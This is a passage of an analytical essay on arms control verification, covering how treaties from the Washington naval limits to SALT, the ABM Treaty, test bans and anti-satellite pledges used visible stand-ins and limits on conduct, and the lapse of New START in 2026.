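In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and fellow political scientist Tristan Volpe use two properties to try to explain why the conflict between openness and security is severe for some technologies and mild for others. The first is distinguishability, or how easily military uses of a technology can be told from civilian ones. When it is low, states need more monitoring to catch cheating. The second is integration, or how widely a technology is used across armed forces and the civilian economy. When it is high, each inspection reveals more information unrelated to the treaty.

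They assessed distinguishability by asking whether military and civilian versions look different, come from different production processes and appear in different places. They also asked how long it takes to convert one into the other. For integration, they looked at the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies spread further. They rated both properties as low or high for 24 weapons technologies. Some technologies changed over time, which gave them 29 episodes to compare with the record of negotiations.

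| Type of technology | Episodes | Expected result | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Few technical obstacles to a deal | Long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Deals with intrusive inspections | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Deals that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections | Warships, tanks, aircraft |
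| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Almost no deals | Biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, recent drones |

Military use is much easier to identify at a missile silo than at a biotechnology plant. By the 1970s Soviet military missiles sat in concrete silos at isolated bases, while rockets for launching satellites stood above ground at well-known space centres. Neither kind of rocket had many other uses. In a biotechnology plant, as Daley points out, the same fermenter could make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector would have to look closely at what was in it, and might discover a company's most valuable process. States did agree to ban biological weapons, but without any system for verifying the ban.

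Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But states have accepted international inspectors in their civilian nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe think this is because the plants are isolated and reveal little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal its nuclear technology, but it mentioned no wider security risk.

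Satellites show how a technology can become harder to limit. In 1967 the United States was willing to ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, because it thought it could recognise them. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite could be used either to repair it or to wreck it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans had no easy way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Armed forces and businesses also used satellites for so many purposes by then that inspections would have revealed too much sensitive information.

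Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rated both the technologies and how well each episode fit the theory. They also count the absence of limits on motor vehicles as strong support, although it is hard to see which government would have wanted such limits. The detailed histories of rockets and satellites are better evidence, because in each case the negotiations went differently after the technology changed.

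The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded with SALT I eight years later, and scholars disagree about why. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had already found the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962, but could not distinguish the missile programme from the space programme because both used the same boosters and pads. The negotiators' choice of what to limit probably helped as well. The 1964 proposal would have frozen the characteristics of missiles as well as their number, and satellites can't see most of those characteristics.

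Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be hard to distinguish from civilian AI and very widely used, and they suggest that states may do better to limit behaviour than the technology itself.

### Other reasons for counting hardware

Treaties may have limited hardware for reasons other than verification. Military importance explains why governments wanted treaties, but not the units they chose. Admirals in 1922 did regard the battleship as the decisive naval weapon. But France feared the German army far more than any fleet, and the powers discussed limits on armies and aircraft without agreeing on any. By 1972 the main concern was warheads, yet SALT I counted launchers.

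Hardware also gives negotiators numbers to bargain over. Japan came to Washington in 1921 wanting 70 per cent of the American battleship tonnage and settled for 60, partly because the Americans were reading its telegrams and knew it would accept 60. It is harder to find a midpoint on a rule such as "do not attack merchant ships". But soldiers and military budgets can be counted too, and governments negotiated over both in the early 1930s without success. Numbers made agreement easier only after the parties had found something they could check.

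Legislatures also liked numerical limits. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, and in 1972 Senator Henry Jackson got Congress to ask that future treaties not set lower limits for America than for the Soviet Union. Two years later the two countries agreed in outline on equal totals of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. The Senate clearly influenced the size of the limits, and it probably also reinforced the habit of counting launchers, since senators could compare the totals without knowing much about missiles. War on the Rocks questions whether such parity is always necessary.

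A better rival explanation is that each side tried to limit whatever the other was good at. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several aims at once, including military advantage, disarmament and stability. In 1972 the Soviet Union was still adding launchers and the United States was not, so a freeze on launchers suited Washington. SALT I did not limit multiple warheads (MIRVs), in which the United States was ahead.

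Verification problems don't fully explain that gap. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, but radars and listening posts could track the flight tests that a new MIRV needed. In 1970 the United States proposed banning both testing and deployment, but it also demanded inspections that Moscow was almost certain to reject. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests, which would have let it catch up. A ban on tests alone might have been verifiable, but neither government wanted it enough. Negotiators seem to need units they can observe, and to choose among those the ones that suit them.

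### Competition in what the treaty leaves out

Critics of partial limits usually argue that states put their effort into whatever the treaty does not cover. The Washington Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no total for cruisers, and the main navies were soon building cruisers close to those limits. Before the CFE Treaty took effect, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and other vehicles east of the Urals, where the limits would not apply.

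Multiple warheads are the best-known example. The United States kept its 1,054 land-based launchers after SALT I, but by 1975 it had fitted 550 of them with missiles that carried three warheads each, raising the number of warheads on its land-based missiles from 1,054 to 2,154. It also fitted 496 missiles on 31 submarines with about ten warheads each. The Soviet Union did the same a few years later. By the mid-1980s it had more than 6,000 warheads on about 1,400 land-based launchers, which was fewer launchers than it had in 1972.

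This growth in warheads mattered more than adding the same number of single-warhead missiles would have. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With single-warhead missiles, the attacker would need 2,000 to destroy every silo, twice as many as it has. With ten warheads on each missile, it would need only 200. Both sides then have a reason to fire first in a crisis. A limit on launchers could make this worse, because it encourages each side to put as many warheads as possible on every launcher.

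The United States was already deploying MIRVs before SALT I, officially to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, so the agreement did not start the growth in warheads. The other half of SALT I restricted each country to 200 defensive interceptors, which removed most of that rationale, but the United States kept deploying MIRVs. The critics are right that the launcher limit did not restrain MIRVs, but they have less evidence that the two countries would have built fewer warheads without it.

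Defenders of partial limits reply that even an incomplete treaty narrows the range of forces a state must plan against. *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (2019) argues that reducing uncertainty has always been one of the purposes of arms control. Suppose a planner thinks that in five years a rival could have between 1,500 and 2,500 launchers, with one to six warheads on each. The rival could then have from 1,500 to 15,000 warheads. A treaty that limits launchers to 1,600 lowers the maximum to 9,600 warheads.

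This reply is fairly persuasive for SALT I. American officials had badly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy in the 1960s, and after 1972 they no longer had to guess how many silos it would dig. The range of possible warhead totals was still wide, and later agreements had to address that with other visible evidence.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It was signed in 2010 and allowed each country 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but said Russia would still respect the limits. Russia also stopped the data exchanges the treaty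 required.

Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump did not accept and wanted a new treaty that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes the American official Thomas DiNanno as saying that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". He pointed to China's growing arsenal and to Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover. Russia wants Britain and France to accept limits if China has to.

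At talks in Abu Dhabi in early February, Russian and American officials agreed that they should begin negotiations soon. They reportedly also discussed observing the old limits informally for six months, but the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that any extension would have to be formal (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). At the end of September Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

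Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that they set no timetable and did not mention a three-way agreement to reduce weapons. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, including retired ones. According to Taejun Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China still insists that the other two make large cuts before it accepts limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) suggests that the dialogue had still not begun in December.

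The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. Satellites are much less useful for counting the warheads on each missile, which New START's inspectors used to check. Both countries keep spare warheads in storage and could load some of them onto existing missiles without building new silos.

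## Replacing hidden properties with visible ones

Satellites could not count warheads in the 1970s. SALT I avoided the problem by counting launchers, but SALT II had to limit missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs), so its drafters needed a visible substitute for the warheads. They used a counting rule, which assigns an item to a category by its visible features or test history, regardless of what it carries. Many toll roads similarly charge lorries by the number of axles instead of weighing the load.

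### Counting every missile of a tested type

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250, and only 820 of these could be launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The drafters used flight tests to identify those missiles. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms and Related Documents* reproduces the rule, which includes any type of missile that has ever flown with two or more independently targetable warheads, even if it has also flown with only one.

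Tests were a good stand-in because the other side could track them. To hit several targets, a missile has to turn, release a warhead, turn again and release the next, and engineers need test flights to get this right. Few generals would rely on a release mechanism or a bomb design that had never been tested.

A missile could also carry four warheads in a test but go through the motions of releasing ten, which would teach its engineers most of what they needed to know. SALT II therefore counted each of these manoeuvres as a warhead, even if the missile released nothing. The treaty was less precise about telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test. Each side could encrypt it except where encryption impeded verification, and the two governments later disagreed about when that was.

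Two Soviet missile fields, at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, held both single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles in silos that looked much alike from above. The treaty therefore counted every launcher in both fields as holding a multiple-warhead missile. Any silo built or substantially altered later had to have external features that identified which kind of missile it held.

These rules overstate the real total. In June 1979 the Soviet Union declared 608 land-based launchers in the multiple-warhead category. All three missile types in that category had also flown with a single warhead, and the declaration did not show how many carried only one. If 100 did, the real number would be 508, and the rule would overstate it by about 20 per cent. Under the rule, the Soviet Union could add only 212 more such launchers before reaching 820, instead of the 312 that an exact count would allow.

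The error would be larger if a treaty limited warheads and used test records to count them. SALT II didn't do this, but it listed the largest number of warheads each type of missile had carried in a test. The table applies those numbers to the American force of 1979.

| Missile | Launchers | Most warheads in a test | Warheads normally carried | Total from test records | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
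| Minuteman III (land) | 550 | 7 | 3 | 3,850 | 1,650 |
| Poseidon (submarine) | 496 | 14 | about 10 | 6,944 | about 4,960 |
| Both | 1,046 | | | 10,794 | about 6,610 |

The count from test records is about 63 per cent too high. The United States avoided part of this problem by separately promising not to test or deploy a Minuteman III with more than three warheads.

SALT II never came into force, because President Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both countries still kept to most of its limits until 1986. The START treaty of 1991 assigned each type of missile an agreed number of warheads and let inspectors check that individual missiles carried no more.

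Counting rules can also understate the number of warheads. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although an American B-52 could carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. The United States and Russia accepted this because bombers take hours to arrive and are poor weapons for a surprise attack.

### Telling bombers apart

A satellite can count bombers, but two aircraft with the same airframe may do different jobs. The Soviet Union used 31 Bison aircraft as tankers to refuel other planes in the air, and the United States wanted to be sure that they could not be turned back into bombers. It also planned to put long-range cruise missiles on only some of its B-52s, and the treaty had a separate limit for those.

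SALT II required "functionally related observable differences" between such aircraft, meaning visible features that show whether a plane can do a particular job. A missing bomb bay would qualify, because a plane without one can't drop bombs from inside its body, but a red stripe on the tail would not, because the crew could paint it on a bomber. The Soviet Union had six months from the treaty's entry into force to give its 31 tankers these differences.

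For heavy bombers already in service, the drafters accepted any external difference between those with cruise missiles and those without, even if it didn't affect what the plane could do. The US Air Force therefore added curved fairings where the wings of its missile-carrying B-52Gs met the body, so that Soviet satellites could identify them. This was cheaper than redesigning the aircraft, but it gave less protection against cheating, because if the Air Force had put cruise missiles on a B-52 without fairings, the plane would have looked like one that carried none.

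The two sides agreed to treat the Soviet Tu-142 as a different type from the Bear heavy bomber without relying on visible differences. The Tu-142 hunted submarines but was closely related to the Bear. The agreement applied only to the aircraft in its current form and set no precedent.

### Tests and radars in the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the half of SALT I that restricted missile defences, had already used both test history and visible features. Its drafters worried that a state could build missile defences and claim they were air defences. The two kinds of interceptor can look similar, as American analysts had learned from the sites in the Soviet north-west.

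Article VI of the ABM Treaty (reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) barred each party from giving other systems the ability to stop strategic missiles, and from testing them "in an ABM mode". The ban on the ability is hard to check because photographs can't show what an interceptor could hit. A test against a ballistic missile is much easier to detect. Under Article II (reprinted by National Academies Press), any type of interceptor or radar that a party had tested in this way also counted as part of a missile defence.

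The ban on testing seems to have had some effect. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence detected signals from the radar of a Soviet air-defence missile, the SA-5, during flights of Soviet ballistic missiles. The United States raised this in the joint commission the treaty had set up for complaints. The activity stopped soon afterwards, although the Soviet Union denied breaking the rule.

Radars were a harder case because both sides needed large ones to warn of a nuclear attack. A large radar that detects incoming warheads may also be able to guide interceptors towards them, and a photograph of the building doesn't show which use its owner intends. The drafters chose to restrict location and direction, so each party could build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward".

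An outward-facing radar on the border can detect incoming missiles, but it cannot track them once they have passed overhead towards a city far inland. According to the commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the placement rule was meant to stop such radars from contributing to the defence of the interior. Even if a country later decided to use a border radar for missile defence, the radar would be in the wrong place.

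### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* reported that it was ten storeys high, had been under construction for several years, and could act as the "battle manager" for a nationwide missile defence. The same newspaper's *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that it faced north-east, towards a border almost 3,000 miles away.

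The CIA's *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* quotes a 1985 US government report, which suggested that Moscow might be preparing to defend its whole territory against missiles. Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed as an exception.

This exception made the radar's purpose matter again, but the Soviet explanation was hard to believe because the radar closely resembled known early-warning radars and faced a direction from which American submarine missiles might come. Americans who disagreed about Soviet aims could still agree that the radar was illegal, because the treaty banned both early-warning and battle-management radars there. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) points out that Robert McNamara, George Kennan and other strong supporters of arms control publicly rejected the Soviet explanation.

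Some Soviet officials rejected it in private. Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote in December 1986 that the radar did contradict Article VI because its antenna faced inward. George Washington University has published his note.

The Soviet Union publicly responded with a complaint about new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, neither of which was on the edge of American territory. The United States said that it was only modernising radars that had stood there before the treaty. The Soviet complaint had some merit, since the new radars were much more capable than the old ones, but it did not make the Krasnoyarsk radar legal.

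Moscow let American visitors tour the unfinished radar site in 1987 and stopped construction that October. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reports that the Soviet official who announced the offer still called the radar a space-tracking station. Moscow also proposed turning the site into a space research centre. Washington kept insisting on demolition and would not conclude a treaty on strategic weapons without it.

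In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, James Baker, that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar and that the Soviet Union would dismantle it. The following month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* (1989), he told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" of the treaty and implied that the military had misled civilian leaders. The military may have misled some of them, but Katayev's note shows that the party's staff had understood the problem nearly three years earlier.

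The military had chosen the site mainly to save money. Building at a legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, would have meant terrible weather and almost no local infrastructure. Two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, give this explanation in a book that Arms Control Wonk quotes, and it matches what Shevardnadze told Baker. So the Americans who saw Krasnoyarsk as part of a national missile defence were probably wrong about its purpose, but they could still prove the violation without knowing what Soviet planners wanted.

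The rule worked slowly. Six years passed between the discovery and the admission, and the treaty gave the United States no way to force a resolution. But American officials at first expected the radar to be working by 1987, so they had about four years' warning, and the Soviet Union never switched it on.

### The Backfire bomber

The Backfire, or Tu-22M, was a Soviet bomber that first flew in 1969. The Soviet Union based its Backfires mostly within reach of Europe and the surrounding seas, and divided them about equally between its air force and navy. The question for SALT II was whether the bomber could also attack the United States, in which case it might count as a heavy bomber.

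American analysts measured the Soviet Backfire bomber in satellite photographs, worked out how much fuel it could hold, and calculated how far it could fly. In 1976 the CIA put its range at 3,525 to 4,150 nautical miles, and the US Air Force put it at 5,400. After the Cold War the true figure turned out to be about 3,700 nautical miles (6,800 kilometres), according to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*. The article also describes how the head of Air Force intelligence pressured a contractor whose results supported the CIA.

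Even the correct range didn't settle whether the Backfire counted as intercontinental. SALT II treated a missile as intercontinental if it could fly more than 5,500 kilometres. The Backfire could fly that far too, but a bomber, unlike a missile, is usually expected to return. A Backfire could reach parts of the United States only if it flew high and slowly and then landed in a third country, or refuelled on the way. It had a probe for refuelling in flight, but the Soviet Union had few tankers.

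A rule that every Backfire counted as a heavy bomber would have been easy to check. The United States asked for one, but the Soviet Union refused. Congressional armed services committees projected a force of about 400 Backfires by 1985. Counting them would have used up more than a sixth of the Soviet limit of 2,250, although the planes were mainly for use around Europe and at sea. Moscow argued that if the Backfire counted, so should American aircraft in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union. The State Department and the Pentagon did not want to reopen that question.

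The negotiators tried compromises, which Croker (1980) traces in detail in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*. In January 1976 Henry Kissinger offered to leave out the 120 Backfires already built and count only later ones. When Moscow refused, he suggested a limit of 275 until 1982, again without success. The Carter administration looked for signs that would distinguish a Backfire with a European mission from one with an intercontinental mission, such as Arctic bases, training flights and tankers stationed nearby. These signs were visible, but a state could change most of them in a few days by moving aircraft.

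Brezhnev had personally assured two American presidents that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber, and he treated further demands as an insult. He finally agreed to give Carter a written statement at the Vienna summit in June 1979. In it, the Soviet Union described the plane as a medium-range bomber and promised not to give it the ability to strike the United States, by refuelling it in flight or in any other way. The Soviet Union also promised not to increase the production rate, but gave no figure.

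When Carter asked Brezhnev to confirm that the rate was 30 a year, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, refused to answer. Croker recounts that Carter lectured the Soviet delegation the next day, banging the table, until Brezhnev confirmed the number. Carter then stated for the record that the United States regarded the Soviet commitments as essential to the treaty.

The United States could check the Backfire's production rate fairly well by using satellites to photograph finished aircraft at the factory in Kazan. Analysts later counted 30.5 aircraft for the year to July 1983. They could also watch for a larger tanker fleet, and Vance told senators that the United States would notice if the Soviet Union paired tankers with Backfires. A longer range was harder to detect, since engineers could improve the engines or add internal fuel tanks. Nobody could check whether Soviet war plans included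 one-way flights to America.

Many in Congress were unimpressed. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft report called the statement "an assurance that does not assure", objecting that the Soviet Union had promised not to give the plane a capability it already had. A panel of the House Armed Services Committee wanted every Backfire counted and warned that satellites might miss significant improvements. Senator Carl Levin, who supported the treaty, wondered whether the United States would really abandon it if the factory built 31 or 32 planes in a year.

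The Senate Foreign Relations Committee was more favourable. It wanted Moscow to confirm that the statement was legally binding, but rejected an amendment to count each Backfire as three quarters of a strategic weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the plane should have counted in full, yet they valued the limit of 30 a year more than the other promises. They had good reason, since it was the easiest promise to check.

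The Soviet Union seems to have more or less kept its word. It had built just under 500 Backfires when production ended in 1993, and it did not assemble the tankers it would have needed to send them to America in large numbers. But Moscow apparently never planned to use the plane that way, so its compliance is little evidence of how strong the assurance was. The critics were right that the statement would not have stopped a government that had such plans.

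### What visible stand-ins cost

Rules based on visible features also restrict things that nobody wanted to limit. SALT II's limits on long-range cruise missiles covered conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, because the two can look the same. Carter had wanted to exempt conventional missiles but, according to Croker, changed his mind after Brzezinski pointed out that the Soviet Union could then put cruise missiles on its Backfire bombers and call the missiles conventional.

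Both governments could accept a rule that counted some single-warhead missiles as multiple-warhead ones, because they could plan their forces around it. But the Soviet Union objected to counting Backfires, since including hundreds of bombers meant for Europe would have forced it to scrap other weapons aimed at the United States.

Governments also design weapons to fit the rules. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based missile. A missile counted as new if, among other things, its length, diameter or weight differed by more than 5 per cent from an existing type. The Soviet Union named the SS-24 as its one new missile, then also deployed the SS-25, which it described as a modernised version of the 1960s SS-13. The Reagan administration called this a violation, and the two sides disagreed because they measured the missiles differently. A wider margin would have reduced such arguments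 but allowed more new missiles.

Stand-ins also become less reliable as technology changes. In 1972 an interceptor that could stop an intercontinental missile was very different from one for use against aircraft. By the 1990s the United States and Russia were both developing defences against shorter-range missiles, and these defences fell somewhere between the two. In 1997 the two countries agreed to a new rule against testing them on targets faster than 5 kilometres a second, compared with about 7 for an arriving intercontinental warhead. The agreement never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

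In November 2020 a US Navy ship destroyed a target simulating an intercontinental missile, using an interceptor developed to stop shorter-range missiles. The ship relied on tracking data from sensors elsewhere, so a rule about the location of large radars would have been a poor guide to what it could do.

### When a stand-in works

A visible property can stand in for a hidden one if a state can't change the hidden one without also changing the visible one, and if the other side can see that change in time to respond. The next table applies this test to the main cases.

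| Hidden change | What a state would have to do | Would the other side see it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Develop multiple warheads for a new missile | Test the release mechanism in flight | Yes |
| Put one warhead on a type already tested with several | Work under the nose cone | No, so the rule counts it as having several |
| Use a cruise-missile B-52 without markings | Fit missiles to an ordinary B-52 | Perhaps, if the missiles hang under the wings |
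| Turn an air-defence interceptor into a missile defence | Test it against a ballistic missile | Probably in 1972, less surely by the 1990s |
| Build a radar to guide interceptors deep inside the country | Put up a very large building inland | Yes, by several years |
| Send a Backfire to attack the United States | Load it with bombs and fly one way | No |

The condition needs to hold only for changes that add to a threat, because those are the dangerous ones to miss. If a state removes warheads without anyone noticing, its force looks larger than it is, which does no harm to security. Drafters can therefore tolerate a rule that often overcounts, provided both sides can accept restrictions on the items it covers.

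The tests and the radar rule met this condition because the dangerous step required a flight or a large building. The Backfire did not, because the same aircraft could attack a port in Norway or a city in America, depending on its orders. Autonomous weapons raise the same difficulty, since a drone that no longer waits for human approval can look exactly as it did before.

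## Limiting conduct instead of hardware

The negotiators let the Soviet Union keep the Backfire bomber and settled for a promise about how it would equip and use the plane. Such limits on conduct are more common than one might expect from the long lists of launchers and tanks in arms control treaties. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using poison gas in war but not stockpiling it. The ABM Treaty's ban on certain missile tests also limited conduct. Some of these limits have held for decades, and others collapsed as soon as a war began.

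The difference depends partly on whether others can detect the forbidden act, whether preparations for it look different from permitted activity, how quickly a party could resume it, and whether a party would gain anything by being the only one to break the limit.

A village can enforce a ban on fireworks without searching anyone's shed, because everybody hears the bang. A ban on reading other people's letters is harder to enforce, because a careful snoop can steam an envelope open and reseal it unnoticed. But this hardly matters if nobody in the village cares what is in the letters.

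### Nuclear tests

A nuclear explosion in the open air produces a flash, a pressure wave and radioactive debris that drifts across borders. An underground explosion mainly shakes the ground, as an earthquake does. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study whether they could detect each kind. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons.

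A tremor does not show what caused it, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year in August 1960, while the United States wanted 20, and withdrew the idea in November 1961. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three again, believing that the American ambassador to the talks, Arthur Dean, had said two to four might be enough. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, well below the earlier American request for 12 to 20.

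By April 1963 the dispute had narrowed to seven inspections against three. Burr and Montford explain that the old figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 of them a year. If ten of those 100 were secret tests and inspectors chose tremors at random, 20 inspections would give them a 90 per cent chance of visiting at least one test site. The chance would be about 53 per cent with seven inspections and about 27 per cent with three, so the difference was worth arguing about. Real inspectors would do better than these figures, since they would pick the most suspicious tremors.

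Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections, provided the two sides agreed on how inspectors would work. They reached an impasse because Moscow wanted to fix the number of inspections before settling the procedures, and the West wanted the reverse. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, described the impasse in a joint letter to Khrushchev, which the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) reproduces. Khrushchev had also suggested confining inspectors to earthquake zones, but Kennedy objected that an unexplained tremor in a place that rarely has earthquakes would be especially suspicious.

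Khrushchev objected to inspections mainly because they could be used for spying. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution on the inspectors' journey to a site, but this did not address what they might learn there. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". On 15 July 1963 he told the Western negotiators in Moscow that he would not accept even one inspection. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, add that he compared American assurances to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but not the bacon.

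Ten days later the negotiators had a treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind for which anyone had demanded inspectors. Kennedy and Macmillan had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests nearly two years earlier, arguing that it needed no inspections. In May 1963, thirty-four American senators urged a partial ban, according to a history published by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

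The treaty still allowed the three signatories to develop new weapons through underground tests, and Kennedy had won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising an energetic programme of them. A state that secretly tested in the open air would have run a high risk of being caught for information it could mostly get from legal underground tests. France and China, which did not sign, went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but Kimball and Boese think this success also weakened public pressure for a complete ban.

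In 1996, governments agreed to ban all nuclear tests, but the ban has not come into force because nine of the countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The CTBTO already runs a global network to detect tests. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) puts the network's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, or roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima explosion. The network detected all six tests that North Korea has declared.

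Governments can still argue about what happened below that threshold. In February 2026 an American official, Christopher Yeaw, accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports his claim that China had muffled the blast by setting it off inside a large underground chamber. China denied it. Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said the data could not show what caused them. The 1996 treaty would allow inspectors to visit the site, but it is not yet in force.

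Experts have disagreed about muffling since the early test-ban talks. As Daley points out, the technique is real, but whether a state could use it undetected depends on the local rock, the size of the cavity and the other traces left by the digging. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that favoured a cheating state, while supporters stressed how difficult muffling would be. Better instruments can narrow this dispute. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that the United States set off conventional explosives underground on 30 September to improve detection.

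### Tests that destroy satellites

Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in November 2021, leaving more than 1,800 pieces of debris large enough to track. In April 2022, the United States promised not to carry out such tests. Secure World Foundation's *Focus Issue* counts 37 other countries that had made the same pledge by January 2025.

A destructive anti-satellite test produces an even clearer signal than an atmospheric nuclear test. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) quotes the State Department describing the U.S. commitment not to conduct such tests as "verifiable and attributable by many parties". The evidence also lasts for years. A Chinese test in 2007 scattered more than 3,500 pieces of debris, and over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later.

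But preparing to attack satellites remains legal and looks much like ordinary missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that both kinds of weapon need the same rocket motors, guidance and factories. A missile that can carry its payload 2,000 kilometres across the Earth can usually lift it about 1,000 kilometres straight up, which is high enough to reach many satellites. A satellite can even be easier to hit than a missile, since its path is predictable and it cannot dodge much. A state can also practise by firing at an empty point in space, as *UK and South Korea Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests* notes. The United States still tests similar interceptors against ballistic missiles, and the pledge even allows it to shoot down satellites in a war.

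A government could abandon the pledge as fast as it could prepare a launch. The main reason to expect compliance is that a government gains little from a destructive test. The debris endangers its own satellites along with everyone else's, and in June 2022 the International Space Station had to move to avoid fragments from the Russian test. The Secure World Foundation and the Federation of American Scientists both favour a ban, so they have a reason to play down the military value of such tests. But the US Department of Defense also strongly supported the pledge. The best argument against it is that commanders may not trust a weapon they have never fired at a real target.

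A UN resolution in favour of the pledge passed by 155 votes to 9 in December 2022, with Russia and China voting against it. They want a treaty against weapons in orbit, while the United States says that bans on technologies are unworkable and prefers rules on behaviour. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, an October 2026 commentary, concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little. That seems fair. WYSO's *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026) reports that in September the United States confirmed for the first time that it had put weapons in orbit. The testing pledge does not cover them.

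Russia pledged in 2004 never to be the first to place weapons in space. The signal from this pledge is much weaker, because observers still cannot easily tell a repair craft from a weapon. Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023) cites evidence that Russia may have tested orbital weapons in 2017, 2019 and 2021. Nobody outside Russia can be sure, whereas the missile test of November 2021 was public knowledge within a day.

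### Bans that depend on purpose

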